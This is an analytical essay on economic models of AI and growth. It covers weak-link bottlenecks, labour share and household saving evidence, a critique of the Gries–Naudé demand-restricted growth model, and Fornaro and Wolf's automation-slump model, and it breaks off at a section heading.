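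Computers provide some evidence for weak links. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a person's pocket now holds about 100 million times as many transistors as in the early 1970s. Yet computing's share of GDP is still only a few per cent, because prices fell faster than use increased. Aghion and colleagues add that some essential processes face physical limits. For example, better design cannot raise a power station's efficiency above the limit set by thermodynamics.

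Jones and Tonetti base their simulations on the history of American automation. They estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the later growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that more capital and labour cannot explain, would not have happened. Better machines alone would have added little, because people would still have been doing all the remaining tasks. The weak point is that they asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in each period, a measurement they call heroic. In their baseline estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, this minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

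In their simulations, weak links delay an explosion but do not always prevent it. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises only to about 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, output becomes infinite shortly before 2060, provided that the share of tasks left to people falls to zero or approaches it. But if people must always do a few per cent of the tasks, growth eventually falls back to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 per cent a year.

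Much of the disagreement is about how soon machines can take over the last tasks. Jones expects growth to accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks quickly enough.

### Where the models assume that buyers keep up

Aghion and colleagues' assumption about demand is that the economy invests a constant share of output and households consume the rest, regardless of who earns the income. If investment is 20 per cent of output, consumption is 80 per cent. Jones and Tonetti assume the same, but also set aside a fixed share of output for research. Under these assumptions, if a fully automated economy grows by 30 per cent a year, so does consumption, even though nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

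Trammell and Korinek do consider changes in saving, but their concern is that households might save too little. As machines become more productive, the return on saving rises, and people who feel richer might consume more now and invest less. They use the Euler equation to show that this cannot stop the acceleration as long as η, which measures how much households dislike uneven consumption, stays below some limit. For example, at an interest rate of 31 per cent, with a discount rate ρ of 1 per cent and η at 2, households plan for their consumption to grow by 15 per cent a year. The explosion fails only if η rises without limit, and fast enough, as people get richer.

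Trammell and Korinek also cite evidence that people who live mainly on capital income save more than people who live on wages. Since all saving becomes investment in these models, as it does in Solow's, a shift of income from wages to profits can even speed up growth.

In Davidson and colleagues' model, the economic loop is more sensitive to demand than the technological loop. Output can finance research only if somebody buys it or investors expect that somebody will. The technological loop still requires somebody to pay for the computers.

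In one model by Aghion and colleagues, AI can weaken the incentive to innovate. Each innovation takes two steps, and machines can do only the first. As AI speeds up that step, each new product displaces the previous one sooner. The expected profit from the human step falls, and innovation can stop. The cause is competition from the next inventor rather than a lack of customers.

How much these assumptions matter depends on what workers still earn. If machines take over research but production still needs people, growth can explode while workers keep a substantial share of income. Trammell and Korinek also describe a special case in which machines build machines without human help, but making consumer goods still requires labour, with a Cobb–Douglas production function. Workers then keep a constant share of the income from consumer goods, even as output of those goods grows rapidly.

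Weak links also protect wages, because the scarce tasks that people still do have high prices. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines eventually do almost every task, but labour still receives about two thirds of income. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's share of income rises to 100 per cent only if machines take over every task by some date. If people's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, workers keep more than 60 per cent of income. Output can still become infinite in that case if machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

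## From automation to weaker consumption

The argument that automation weakens consumption has two premises: automation lowers the labour share, and workers spend a larger part of their income than the owners of capital do. If both are true and neither group changes the part of its income that it spends, consumption falls as a share of output.

Suppose output is 100, workers spend 95 per cent of their income and owners spend 50 per cent. At a labour share of 60 per cent, consumption is

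0.95 × 60 + 0.50 × 40 = 77

At a labour share of 50 per cent, it is

0.95 × 50 + 0.50 × 50 = 72.5

Investment, government purchases and net exports together must then rise by 4.5 points, from 23 to 27.5, or the economy will not sell everything it can produce. The 4.5 points equal the 10 points of income that change hands multiplied by the 0.45 gap between the two spending rates.

Published models differ widely on that gap. Gries and Naudé assume the largest gap, with households consuming only out of wages. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), a stress test of rapid AI adoption, sets the owners' spending rate at one minus the workers' rate. If workers spend 95 per cent of their income, owners spend only 5 per cent, and consumption falls by 9 points instead of 4.5. Chen cites evidence that workers spend a larger share of their income than owners do, but none that the gap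 is this large.

### Does automation lower the labour share?

When a machine takes over a task, the money that firms used to pay workers for it goes to the machine's owner. The labour share can still remain stable if machines become cheaper at the tasks they already do, or if people find new tasks.

The effect of cheaper machines on labour's share of income depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate σ at 0.92 for the United States, using data from 1954 to 2019, and at 0.72 for eleven other rich countries together, with a wide margin of error. Both estimates are below 1, so cheaper machines would reduce firms' spending on machines relative to wages and raise labour's share.

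These estimates are weak evidence that AI won't lower the labour share. They describe decades in which machines could do only some tasks. AI that can do many more would move whole tasks from workers to machines, whatever the elasticity was before.

New tasks could matter more. If machines each year took over work that accounts for 2 per cent of the economy's costs, and people gained new work worth 1.8 per cent, the labour share would take fifty years to fall from 60 to 50 per cent. If the new work were worth only 1 per cent, the fall would take ten years. Chen reports that Acemoglu and Restrepo found that new tasks have historically offset automation enough to keep the labour share roughly stable over long periods.

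Chen gives three reasons why this may not continue: AI may improve faster than firms and schools can adapt; it automates cognitive work, where people have found most of their new tasks; and each advance may create fewer new tasks than the last. AI that learns quickly might also take over the new tasks soon after they appear.

The American labour share fell from 63.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2000 to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to official figures reported by the newsletter Popular Information. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) reports that the share in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.6 per cent lower than a year earlier, when it was 53.8 per cent (Fortune, 2026). This is a fall of just under one percentage point. The series covers only businesses outside farming, though news reports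 often call it a share of GDP.

AI cannot explain most of this decline. Autor and Kausik cite figures showing that the labour share fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, before generative AI was in use. Economists attribute the decline to technology, globalisation, the growing dominance of large firms, weaker unions and demographic change. The labour share also fits the argument about spending only loosely, because it counts a chief executive's salary as labour income and a pensioner's dividends as capital income.

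### Wages can rise while the labour share falls

The average wage is the labour share multiplied by output per worker. If the share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, output per worker has to grow by 20 per cent to keep the average wage unchanged. If output per worker grows by more than that, workers are better off.

The production function in Fornaro and Wolf's task model implies that, if the number of machines stays the same, automation raises wages only if a worker costs at least e^(1/λ) times as much as a machine, where λ is the labour share and e is about 2.72. This factor is 5.3 at a labour share of 60 per cent and 7.4 at 50 per cent.

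But a firm gains from automating as soon as a machine is slightly cheaper than a worker. Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation "so-so" if it displaces workers but raises productivity only a little. In this model, even a machine that costs half as much as a worker lowers wages at first.

Fornaro and Wolf find that real wages have to fall early in a rise in automation for everybody to stay in work. Wages can recover as owners build more machines, which makes the remaining human work more productive. In the medium run, workers consume more than before because higher production outweighs their smaller share of it, but only if the central bank keeps the economy at full employment.

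Autor and Kausik are more optimistic. They prove that, in a competitive economy, the labour share that maximises wages depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that the labour share is above that level in all twelve countries they study, and that its fall in the United States produced about 16 per cent of wage growth there between 1954 and 2019.

The theorem is useful, but the estimates deserve little weight because they depend on the choice of unit. The main term in Autor and Kausik's formula is the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured in dollars. If it were measured in thousands of dollars, the American figure would be below 1 and its logarithm would be negative. Autor and Kausik warn that if firms with market power are causing the labour share to fall, wages should fall too.

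*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* likewise finds that AI lowers wages only if it replaces labour far more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates come from earlier technology, so they are weak evidence about AI that can do most jobs. For now, American wages are not keeping up with productivity. Quartz (2026) reports that output per hour in the first quarter of 2026 was 2.8 per cent higher than a year earlier, while hourly pay adjusted for consumer prices fell by 1.4 per cent during the quarter.

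Rising wages do not remove the need for other spending. Suppose automation raises output from 100 to 130 while the labour share falls from 60 to 50 per cent:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 130 |
| Workers' consumption | 57 | 62 |
| Owners' consumption | 20 | 33 |
| Other spending needed | 23 | 36 |

Total consumption rises by 22 per cent, so a falling share of a growing total can leave both groups much better off. Total consumption would rise as long as output grew by more than about 6 per cent. But output reaches 130 only if other spending rises by 55 per cent, which the example assumes.

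Cheaper goods do not raise consumption's share of output either. If prices halve and money wages stay the same, workers can buy twice as much. But at a labour share of 50 per cent, consumption is still only 72.5 per cent of output, because lower prices reduce the value of both consumption and output.

### Do owners spend less of their income?

Much of the research on the marginal propensity to consume is about windfalls such as tax rebates. A household that lives paycheck to paycheck may spend most of a $1,000 rebate within months, while a household with savings spreads it over years. In 2014, Greg Kaplan, Giovanni Violante and Justin Weidner found the strongest spending response among households that own illiquid assets, such as a home, but hold little cash.

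A household can use savings to get through a bad year, but if its pay falls for good, it must eventually spend less. Automation would lower the labour share for a long time, so the relevant evidence is on how much people adjust their spending to lasting changes in income.

Comparing the share of income that rich and poor households consume in a single year is misleading, because some people with high incomes are having an unusually good year and save part of the money for worse ones. Milton Friedman argued in 1957 that, apart from such fluctuations, rich and poor households consume the same fraction of their income.

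Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, tested this with three American household surveys, mostly from the 1980s. One survey recorded the wealth of 728 working-age households in 1983 and again in 1989. In that survey, the typical household saved 1 per cent of its income in the bottom fifth of incomes, 24 per cent in the top fifth and 51 per cent in the top 1 per cent. They then ranked households by signs of lasting income, such as education and earnings in other years, to remove the effect of good and bad years. When households were ranked by their income six years earlier, the bottom fifth saved 2 per cent and the top fifth 25 per cent.

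The figure for the top 1 per cent matches the spending rate of 50 per cent in the worked example, but it probably overstates the effect on demand because it counts every increase in wealth as saving, including gains from higher share prices. An owner whose shares gain value has not withheld any wages or profits from spending. In another of the surveys, the saving rate excluding most such gains rises only from 1 per cent in the bottom fifth to 14 per cent in the top fifth. Dynan and colleagues also found that rich and poor households differ less in how much they save out of extra income than in their overall saving rates.

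Straub (2019), in *Consumption, Savings, and the Distribution of Permanent Income*, reached a similar conclusion with newer data from a long-running American survey, which since 1999 has recorded most of what the same households earn and spend. Straub used households' later incomes, or their incomes on entering the labour market, to isolate the lasting part of their income. Consumption rises by only about 0.7 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in lasting income.

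If this relationship held at all income levels, a household with ten times the lasting income of another would consume only five times as much. If the poorer household spent 95 per cent of its income, the richer one would spend 48 per cent. But Straub measures income from work, so he compares high earners with low earners rather than workers with owners.

*Do the Rich Really Save More?* (Llanes, Thompson and Volz, 2025), the newest American study, finds that the difference in saving is mostly at the top. It compares the wealth of households aged 48 to 62, including pensions and Social Security, with everything they had earned from work. The ratio of wealth to earnings was about 0.25 throughout the bottom six tenths of lifetime earners, 0.45 in the ninth tenth and 1.01 in the top 2 per cent. Without unrealised capital gains, it was still 0.71 in the top 2 per cent and about 0.20 in the bottom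 six tenths. Spending would therefore fall if income moved to the very top, but would hardly change if it moved from low-paid to middle-paid workers.

Andreas Fagereng and colleagues, however, found in Norwegian tax records that wealthier families save more only because their assets gain value. Llanes and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ranking families by wealth, which puts many retired people near the top. Among families aged 30 to 59, the wealthiest save a larger share of their income in Norway too.

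Household surveys also miss the saving that companies do on behalf of their owners. Suppose a company earns a profit of 10, pays out 4 in dividends and keeps 6. An owner who spends the whole dividend appears to save nothing, yet only 40 per cent of the profit has been spent on consumption. If companies keep their AI profits, the gap in spending could be large even if shareholders save little of their dividends.

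Some workers are also owners. Llanes and colleagues report that pensions promising a set retirement income make up about 15 per cent of American household wealth, and pensions whose value depends on contributions and investment returns make up another 15 per cent. If a quarter of all profits went to people who spend 95 per cent of their income, the fall in consumption in the worked example would shrink from 4.5 to 3.4 points. However, pension wealth often cannot be spent until retirement, so at first it adds to saving. Ownership is also concentrated, and the richest 5 per cent of households held 61 per cent of American net worth in 2022.

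AI may also take income from people who already save a lot. According to estimates that Chen cites, the top fifth of American earners account for 47 to 65 per cent of consumer spending, and many of them do office work that AI can automate. Losing one of their jobs removes more spending than losing a low-paid job, but less per dollar of lost income, because high earners spend a smaller share of their pay. The top fifth save 24 per cent of their income. If the workers who lose income therefore spend 76 per cent of it, and owners spend 50 per cent of theirs, shifting 10 points of income from workers to owners lowers consumption by only 2.6 points.

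### What happened when income moved to the top

The United States has already been through a large shift in income toward high earners. *What Explains the Decline in r\*?*, by Mian, Straub and Sufi, uses surveys from 1950 to 2019 to compare households born in the same period, so that age differences do not distort the result. The top tenth of earners in each group saved between 10 and 20 percentage points more of their income than the rest. By 2019, the top tenth's share of income was almost 15 percentage points higher than before the 1980s.

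From these figures, Mian and colleagues estimate that the top tenth saved an extra 3 to 3.5 per cent of national income from 1995 to 2019, roughly a fifth of the income that moved. At the same rate, a 10-point shift from workers to owners would lower consumption by about 2 points, less than half the fall in the worked example. The effect would be larger if the money went mainly to the richest 1 per cent.

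Mian, Straub and Sufi (2020), in *The Saving Glut of the Rich*, estimated this smaller group's saving in two ways, from income minus consumption and from changes in wealth. By both estimates, the group saved more after 2000 than in the 1960s and 1970s, by about 3 per cent of national income.

Yet total national saving fell. The government and the bottom 90 per cent of households saved less or borrowed more, so the country consumed a larger share of its income even as the rich saved more. This is the clearest evidence against a simple forecast from the labour share, because the arithmetic of 77 and 72.5 depends on other groups' spending rates staying constant, and they changed. However, borrowing may only postpone the problem, because debtors later make payments to people who spend a smaller share of the money. Mian, Straub and Sufi build a model in *Indebted Demand* in which large debts weaken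 demand for this reason.

If central banks cut rates to keep spending up, the extra saving can lower interest rates instead of output. Auclert and Rognlie (2017), in *Aggregate Demand and the Top 1 Percent*, calculate that the rise of the top 1 per cent can explain a fall of 0.45 to 0.85 percentage points in long-run real interest rates. Straub attributes about 1 percentage point of the decline in the natural rate since the 1980s, roughly a third of the total, to rising inequality in long-term earnings.

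If interest rates cannot fall, output falls instead. In Equitable Growth's *Income inequality and aggregate demand in the United States*, Auclert and Rognlie model a rise in earnings inequality about as large as the one in the United States since the 2000s. Output falls by less than 0.2 per cent if the rise lasts one year, but stays about 2 per cent lower if it is permanent. The main reason is that greater inequality makes each household's future income more uncertain, so people save more as a precaution. Without the added uncertainty, the effect nearly disappears, unless the rich prefer to save a larger share of their lasting income, as Straub finds.

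In the same model, Auclert and Rognlie find that demand rises when income moves from wages to profits, which is an important objection to the argument about the labour share. If a company's annual profit rises from 5 to 6 and investors require a return of 5 per cent, the company's value rises from 100 to 120. Savers then own more wealth without having cut their spending, so they can consume more.

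Fornaro and Wolf reach the opposite conclusion because the owners in their model value wealth for its own sake. Competition between firms in the model also removes any profit beyond the normal return on machines, so there is less extra profit to raise share prices. The high saving rates of the richest households support Fornaro and Wolf's description of owners. But if a few AI companies earn large and lasting profits, higher share prices could offset part of the fall in consumption.

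Transfers could offset the rest. In the worked example, each point of income that the government takes from owners and gives to workers raises consumption by 0.45 points, so a transfer of 10 points would bring consumption back to 77. Public ownership of capital is another way to spread the income. Autor and Kausik give the example of Norway, which invests its oil profits in a sovereign wealth fund for the benefit of its citizens. Such a fund supports consumption only when it pays money out, because the income it keeps is saved.

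## The Gries–Naudé model of demand-restricted growth

A fall in consumption can hold back long-run growth only if no other spending replaces it and the shortfall is permanent. In 2020, Gries and Naudé built a model in which both conditions hold. They wanted to explain why advanced countries had high employment but stagnating wages, productivity and GDP despite the excitement about AI. In their model, therefore, everyone has a job, and weak demand shifts workers from making goods to finding customers instead of causing mass unemployment.

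### From tasks to products

Production begins with a fixed range of tasks. Ordinary workers can do all of them, and IT specialists equipped with AI can do some of them. As in Fornaro and Wolf's task model, firms give each task that both can do to whichever is cheaper. Better AI makes specialists more productive, so firms automate more tasks, but every automated task still requires a specialist.

Gries and Naudé call the combined result of all the tasks human services, H. The parameter σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When the division of tasks between ordinary labour and AI is fixed, σ is also the elasticity of substitution between the two, so it describes two kinds of substitution that Jones and Tonetti treat separately.

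Ordinary workers receive a fraction φL of the income from human services, and the rest goes to the specialists, the model's "AI providers". Better AI always lowers φL if σ is above 1 and, as in other task models, can lower it even if σ is smaller. Workers gain no new tasks to replace those they lose, since the total number of tasks is constant.

Firms that make final goods combine human services with intermediate goods, such as components or specialised software, which they buy from start-ups:

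Q = N · P^(1−α) · x^α

Here Q is output, N is the number of different intermediate goods on the market, x is the amount of each that firms use, and P is the part of human services that goes into production. Making the intermediate goods uses a fraction α² of output, and the remaining 1 − α² is GDP. After a one-off improvement in AI, output can keep growing only if N does.

The rest of human services, S = H − P, goes into selling. A firm that sells less than it makes believes that customers do not know enough about its products, so it moves people from production to marketing. The model assumes that finding a buyer for an existing unit always earns more than making another one, so firms increase marketing until they expect to sell everything. Customers also search for products, and lose a fraction θ of their wages by searching.

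Inventions of new intermediate products arrive at a fixed pace from outside the model, and start-ups try to find buyers for them. Buyers are easier to find when firms are using more intermediate goods, which a matching function expresses:

Ṅ = X^γ · Ȧ^(1−γ)

Ṅ is the number of products launched in a year, Ȧ is the number of new inventions, and X is total demand for intermediate goods. The exponent γ, which Gries and Naudé also write as ϕ, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how strongly demand affects launches. If γ is ½, doubling demand raises launches by 41 per cent for the same number of inventions.

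### Who earns the income and who spends it

Workers receive a fraction φL/(1+α) of GDP, AI providers receive (1−φL)/(1+α), and the financiers who pay for the launches receive the remaining α/(1+α). When AI improves and φL falls, income moves from workers to AI providers, while the financiers' share stays the same.

In the model, only workers consume. Gries and Naudé justify this by supposing that workers are impatient and cannot borrow, so they spend all their wages. Financiers may consume something at first, but their consumption grows more slowly than the economy and eventually becomes a negligible part of it. AI providers, including IT specialists, count as rich households and save all their income.

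Consumption is therefore the workers' share of GDP, less what they lose in searching:

C = c(1−θ)Y, where c = φL/(1+α)

The only other spending is on launches. If each launch costs ν, investment is νṄ. GDP equals consumption plus investment, so

Y = c(1−θ)Y + νṄ

and solving for Y gives

Y = νṄ / (1 − c(1−θ))

The factor 1/(1 − c(1−θ)) is a Keynesian multiplier. Money spent on a launch becomes income. Workers spend their part of that income, which creates more income, and so on in ever smaller rounds.

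Suppose α is 1/3, θ is zero, and AI lowers φL from 0.8 to 0.6:

| | φL = 0.8 | φL = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of GDP (c) | 60% | 45% |
| AI providers' share | 15% | 30% |
| Financiers' share | 25% | 25% |
| Multiplier | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| GDP if launches cost 40 in total | 100 | 73 |

To keep GDP at 100, spending on launches would have to rise from 40 to 55.

The extreme assumption about saving matters less than one might expect. If AI providers and financiers spent half their income, the multiplier would still fall by 27 per cent, from 5 to 3.6. If workers also spent only 95 per cent of their wages, it would fall by 23 per cent.

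It matters far more that investment in this model, unlike in standard growth models, does not respond to saving. The number of launches depends on inventions and on sales of intermediate goods, so nobody borrows the extra money that AI providers save. Launches are also the only form of investment. In a footnote to their 2021 paper, Gries and Naudé explain that "investment" does not include building up a stock of capital, so nobody in the model builds a factory or a data centre.

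Gries and Naudé also treat the money that households lose in searching as an "iceberg cost", which disappears from the economy between buyer and seller. In reality, when a shopper pays a broker or a delivery service, somebody receives that money as income and spends part of it.

### Why the shortfall can last

Firms in this model that lack customers respond only by putting more effort into selling, whereas most economists would expect them to cut their prices. The economy settles into what Gries and Naudé call a no-expectation-error equilibrium. A firm makes an expectation error if its average sales differ from what it planned, and it revises its plans until the two match. Once they match, neither firms nor customers have a reason to change their behavior.

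The output lost in such an economy is what marketing staff could have made. Nobody notices the loss, because goods do not pile up in warehouses and managers regard their marketing budgets as a normal cost of business. A firm that moved its marketing staff back to production would only end up with unsold goods.

Firms need so much marketing in this equilibrium, even though total demand equals output on average, because of an assumption that each firm's own sales problems are worse when total demand is low. Suppose demand is 10 per cent below output in bad years and 10 per cent above it in good years, and that a typical firm loses sales worth 8 per cent of its output in a bad year, because customers are then hard to reach, but gains only 2 per cent in a good one. Its sales then fall short of its output by 3 per cent on average, even though the good and bad years cancel out for the economy as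 a whole.

Selling and searching have to make up for this average shortfall. If k is its size, measured by the services needed to overcome it when customers do not search at all, the services that go into selling are

S = k(1−θ)

Suppose human services are 100, k is 25 and θ is 0.2. Firms then use 20 for selling and 80 for production, so the economy produces 80 per cent of its potential output. If firms' own problems were unrelated to the state of the economy, k would be zero and nothing would keep output below potential. The permanent shortfall therefore depends on a correlation for which Gries and Naudé offer no evidence. It also depends on the absence of the usual remedies, since the model has no central bank and its firms have no reason to cut prices.

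### What better AI does to growth

The conditions for launches and for total demand together determine how fast the economy grows:

g = gₐ · (b · m)^(γ/(1−γ))

Here g is the growth rate of GDP, gₐ is the growth rate of the stock of inventions, and m is the multiplier. The constant b combines α with the costs of launching a product and making intermediate goods. If γ is ½, the exponent is 1 and growth is proportional to the multiplier.

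Human services do not appear in this equation, so better AI can change growth only through the multiplier. Better AI lowers the multiplier by reducing workers' share of income. But it also raises the multiplier by giving firms more services to use for selling. Households then need to search less, and they spend more of their wages on goods.

The example economy can illustrate the balance. With c at 0.6 and θ at 0.2, its multiplier is 1.92. Let γ be ½ and growth 2 per cent a year, and suppose better AI raises human services by 2 per cent and lowers φL by 1.5 per cent:

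| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human services | 100 | 102 |
| Services used in production | 80 | 81.5 |
| Services used in selling | 20 | 20.5 |
| Wages lost in searching | 20% | 18% |
| Multiplier | 1.92 | 1.94 |
| Growth per year | 2.00% | 2.02% |

GDP immediately rises by 1.9 per cent, slightly less than human services do, and wages rise by only 0.4 per cent. Growth is a little faster afterwards.

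In the abstract of the 2020 paper, Gries and Naudé conclude that if σ is high, AI "will unambiguously reduce aggregate demand and slow down GDP growth". In the body, however, they derive an ambiguous effect, which turns negative only if both AI and σ are large enough.

Even the weaker conclusion does not follow. According to their formula, growth slows only if φL falls by more than H/S per cent for every 1 per cent increase in human services. In the example economy, H/S is 100/20, so φL would have to fall by more than 5 per cent. Gries and Naudé try to prove that a large σ can cause such a fall, but they multiply the fall in φL by H/S, whereas in their formula H/S multiplies the increase in services. The proof fails when this error is corrected. Their corrected formulas, published in 2021, imply that φL always falls by less than 1 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in services. A small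 improvement in AI therefore cannot slow growth in this model.

For large improvements, suppose φL in the example keeps falling by about three quarters of a per cent for every 1 per cent that services grow. Growth then rises to about 2.2 per cent by the time services have grown by a fifth. At that point households no longer lose any wages in searching, so this effect can't raise the multiplier any further.

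Beyond this point, the equations have no solution in which workers spend no more than their wages. Selling can absorb at most 25 units of services, and there is too little spending to buy everything the rest could produce. The model does not describe what happens to the surplus. If it stood idle, growth would decline with labour's share, to about 1 per cent a year as wages disappeared. The pessimistic conclusion may therefore hold for very capable AI, but such an economy would have plainly visible idle capacity, unlike the fully employed economies that Gries and Naudé set out to explain.

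### Earlier and later versions

The first version of the model, published in 2018, is simpler and more pessimistic. Labour and AI produce human services directly, without separate tasks, and AI improves gradually instead of once. Firms use part of their output for promotion, and households do not search. Better AI therefore cannot raise the multiplier. Growth follows the same equation with θ at zero, so any AI that lowers labour's share slows growth, however much it adds to capacity. If γ is ½, a fall in the multiplier from 2.5 to 1.8 reduces growth from 2 per cent to slightly less than 1.5 per cent.

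Gries and Naudé reported a more optimistic result, that AI raises growth unless σ is very high, because they dropped the exponent γ from human services when they derived the change in growth. This error overstates the value of the extra capacity in their model.

The corrected result is that, with α at 1/3 and γ at ½, a fall in φL from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers GDP by 47 per cent, even though AI has raised human services by at least a third. But firms would have to spend at least 46 per cent of their output on promotion, and a real firm would surely try lower prices long before that point.

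In 2021, Gries and Naudé changed their description of AI, treating it as a source of abilities, such as recognising patterns, that become useful when people add skill and experience. The equations stayed nearly the same, but correcting the effect of AI on human services changed the sign of the main result. Better AI now raises growth in the model, though weak demand keeps the increase below its potential.

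Gries and Naudé had to add further assumptions to obtain a fall in growth. One is that AI makes products cheaper to launch. Lower launch costs speed up growth in the standard model of product innovation, but here they slow it down because launches are the only investment and their number does not depend on their cost. With γ at ½ and no searching, halving the cost of every launch would halve the growth rate. This follows from assuming that nobody spends the money saved on anything else, and it is a reason to distrust the model's treatment of investment.

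The other added assumption is that AI research takes people and money away from inventing products, which lowers gₐ. This is more plausible, since researchers who build AI systems could have worked on something else. But AI might also speed up invention, a possibility that Gries and Naudé do not consider.

None of the three papers estimates the model's parameters. Gries and Naudé point out that the model's results resemble recent experience in advanced economies, but this is weak support. They cite figures showing that American growth slowed after 2006, before many firms used AI, and they also mention how slowly AI was spreading. AI cannot have moved much income away from workers when few firms had adopted it.

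In their 2024 book, Naudé and colleagues draw on this work to argue more broadly that explosive growth from AI is unlikely and that slow growth, rising inequality and fairly full employment may follow instead. Their premises are that demand can restrict growth and that AI is narrow, meaning that each system is good at specific tasks but lacks general intelligence.

### Does the model rule out explosive growth?

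If the pace of invention stays the same, limited demand rules out explosive growth in the model. Suppose AI kept raising human services by 30 per cent a year. In a supply-driven model, output could grow at least as fast. In the Gries–Naudé model, total spending is a multiple of what start-ups spend on launches. Workers cannot spend more than they earn, so the multiple can never exceed (1+α)/α, which is 4 if α is 1/3. Growth in the example economy could therefore never exceed about 4 per cent a year, however good AI became.

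But in the growth equation, this ceiling is proportional to gₐ. If AI increased the pace of invention fifteenfold and also supplied the human services needed to make the new products, growth in the example would rise from 2 to 30 per cent a year with the same multiplier. If wages then disappeared entirely and the multiplier fell to 1, growth would roughly halve, to about 16 per cent, which is still eight times the original rate.

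The ceiling therefore depends on the assumption that AI does not speed up invention. Models that produce explosive growth do so mainly through faster invention or through machines that build more machines. Gries and Naudé exclude both by assuming that inventions arrive at a fixed pace and that investment consists only of product launches. If firms also invested in robots and data centres, spending could grow without new products, at least while firms expected the machines to be profitable.

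The effect of demand on the growth rate would also fade over time. To derive their growth equation, Gries and Naudé set the number of products on the market equal to the number of inventions, even though the two can grow at different rates. Suppose inventions grow by 2 per cent a year but weak demand initially holds the growth of products to 1 per cent. The number of new inventions then rises relative to the number of products already on the market, and the matching function implies that launches speed up. With γ at ½ and a constant multiplier, products would grow by 1.5 per cent a year after 50 years and by 1.8 per cent after 100. Growth would approach 2 per cent, and there would eventually be half as many products as inventions.

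With this correction, weak demand permanently lowers the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. That is still a serious loss, and the slowdown would last longer than the period most forecasts of AI's effects cover. Strong demand cannot raise long-run growth either, because products cannot outnumber inventions. For output to grow by 30 per cent a year in the long run in this model, the stock of inventions would have to grow at the same rate.

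The premise that AI leaves invention unchanged was harder to defend by the end of 2026 than when Naudé and colleagues wrote. That October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. Scott Aaronson recounts in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that an expert who had worked on the problem for years found a completely new construction in the proof. In November, OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, of the research tasks given to its agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 per cent without help, up from 23 per cent in March. The premise that AI is narrow has also become harder to defend, since the same general-purpose models now prove theorems, write software and carry out research tasks.

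However, completing more research tasks, such as proving theorems, does not necessarily lead to proportionally more inventions. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (2024), Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira model three ways AI could help research: making researchers more productive, adding to their effective number, and making innovation easier in general. In simulations based on American data, AI alone may not be enough to keep speeding up the production of ideas, and growth explodes only under specific and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameters.

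Almeida and colleagues offer a better argument against explosive growth than the demand-restricted model does, because they examine AI's effect on invention, which the model holds fixed. Their argument concerns supply, so if it is right, growth will not explode even if firms can sell everything they produce. If AI does speed up invention, the ceiling in the demand-restricted model rises as well.

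## Spending shortfalls when firms automate, and what policy can do

Unlike the Gries–Naudé model, Fornaro and Wolf's model includes unemployment and a central bank. Automation can therefore cause an ordinary slump in their model, leaving people who want to work unable to find jobs, and policy can end the slump.

### One advance in AI, two outcomes

In Fornaro and Wolf's task model, an advance in AI lets machines take over more tasks, which raises J, the share of income that goes to capital. Workers spend all their wages, while capital owners save partly because they value wealth for its own sake. Money wages change slowly, so firms respond to weaker sales by laying people off.

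Suppose first that the central bank keeps the real interest rate, r, where it was before the advance. Since workers' spending equals their income, the income that goes to capital has to equal the rest of the spending:

J · Y = owners' consumption + investment

This is Kalecki's equation for profits, but Kalecki's argument requires fixed investment and this one does not. In the long run, the stock of machines is worth J·Y/(r + δ), where J·Y is capital income, because owners expect each machine to earn the interest rate, r, and to cover its own wear, δ. Investment replaces the machines that wear out, and owners' consumption depends on their wealth and the interest rate. With r fixed, both depend only on capital income. Only one value of capital income satisfies the equation, and the advance in AI does not change that value, so output is multiplied by the ratio of the old J to the new one.

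In Fornaro and Wolf's example, J rises from 0.40 to 0.43. If output starts at 100, capital income stays at 40 and output falls to 40/0.43 = 93. In their second case, the central bank sets the interest rate at whatever level keeps everybody in work, and the same advance raises output to 110. Their parameters imply these long-run values:

| | Before | Interest rate fixed | Full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
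| Workers' consumption | 60 | 53 | 63 |
| Owners' consumption | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Investment | 29 | 29 | 36 |
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Real interest rate | 5.5% | 5.5% | 4.7% |

Investment leads the boom, because the economy needs more machines to benefit fully from automation. Until firms install enough machines, workers consume less than before.

The two cases differ only in monetary policy. Fornaro and Wolf do not claim to know which is more likely, and they write, "We are not predicting that AI will necessarily lead to a slump."

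The size of the slump is even less certain than its likelihood. If output stayed at 100 after the advance, workers would consume 3 less, but firms would want to invest about 2.2 more and owners would consume about 0.1 more, leaving an initial shortfall of 0.7. This grows to 7 because each unit of lost income reduces spending by about 0.9, which gives a multiplier of about ten. Economists usually find far smaller multipliers for government spending, although they measure them over a few years rather than in the long run. If firms wanted to invest 3 more instead of 2.2, there would be no slump.

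### Inflation first, low interest rates later

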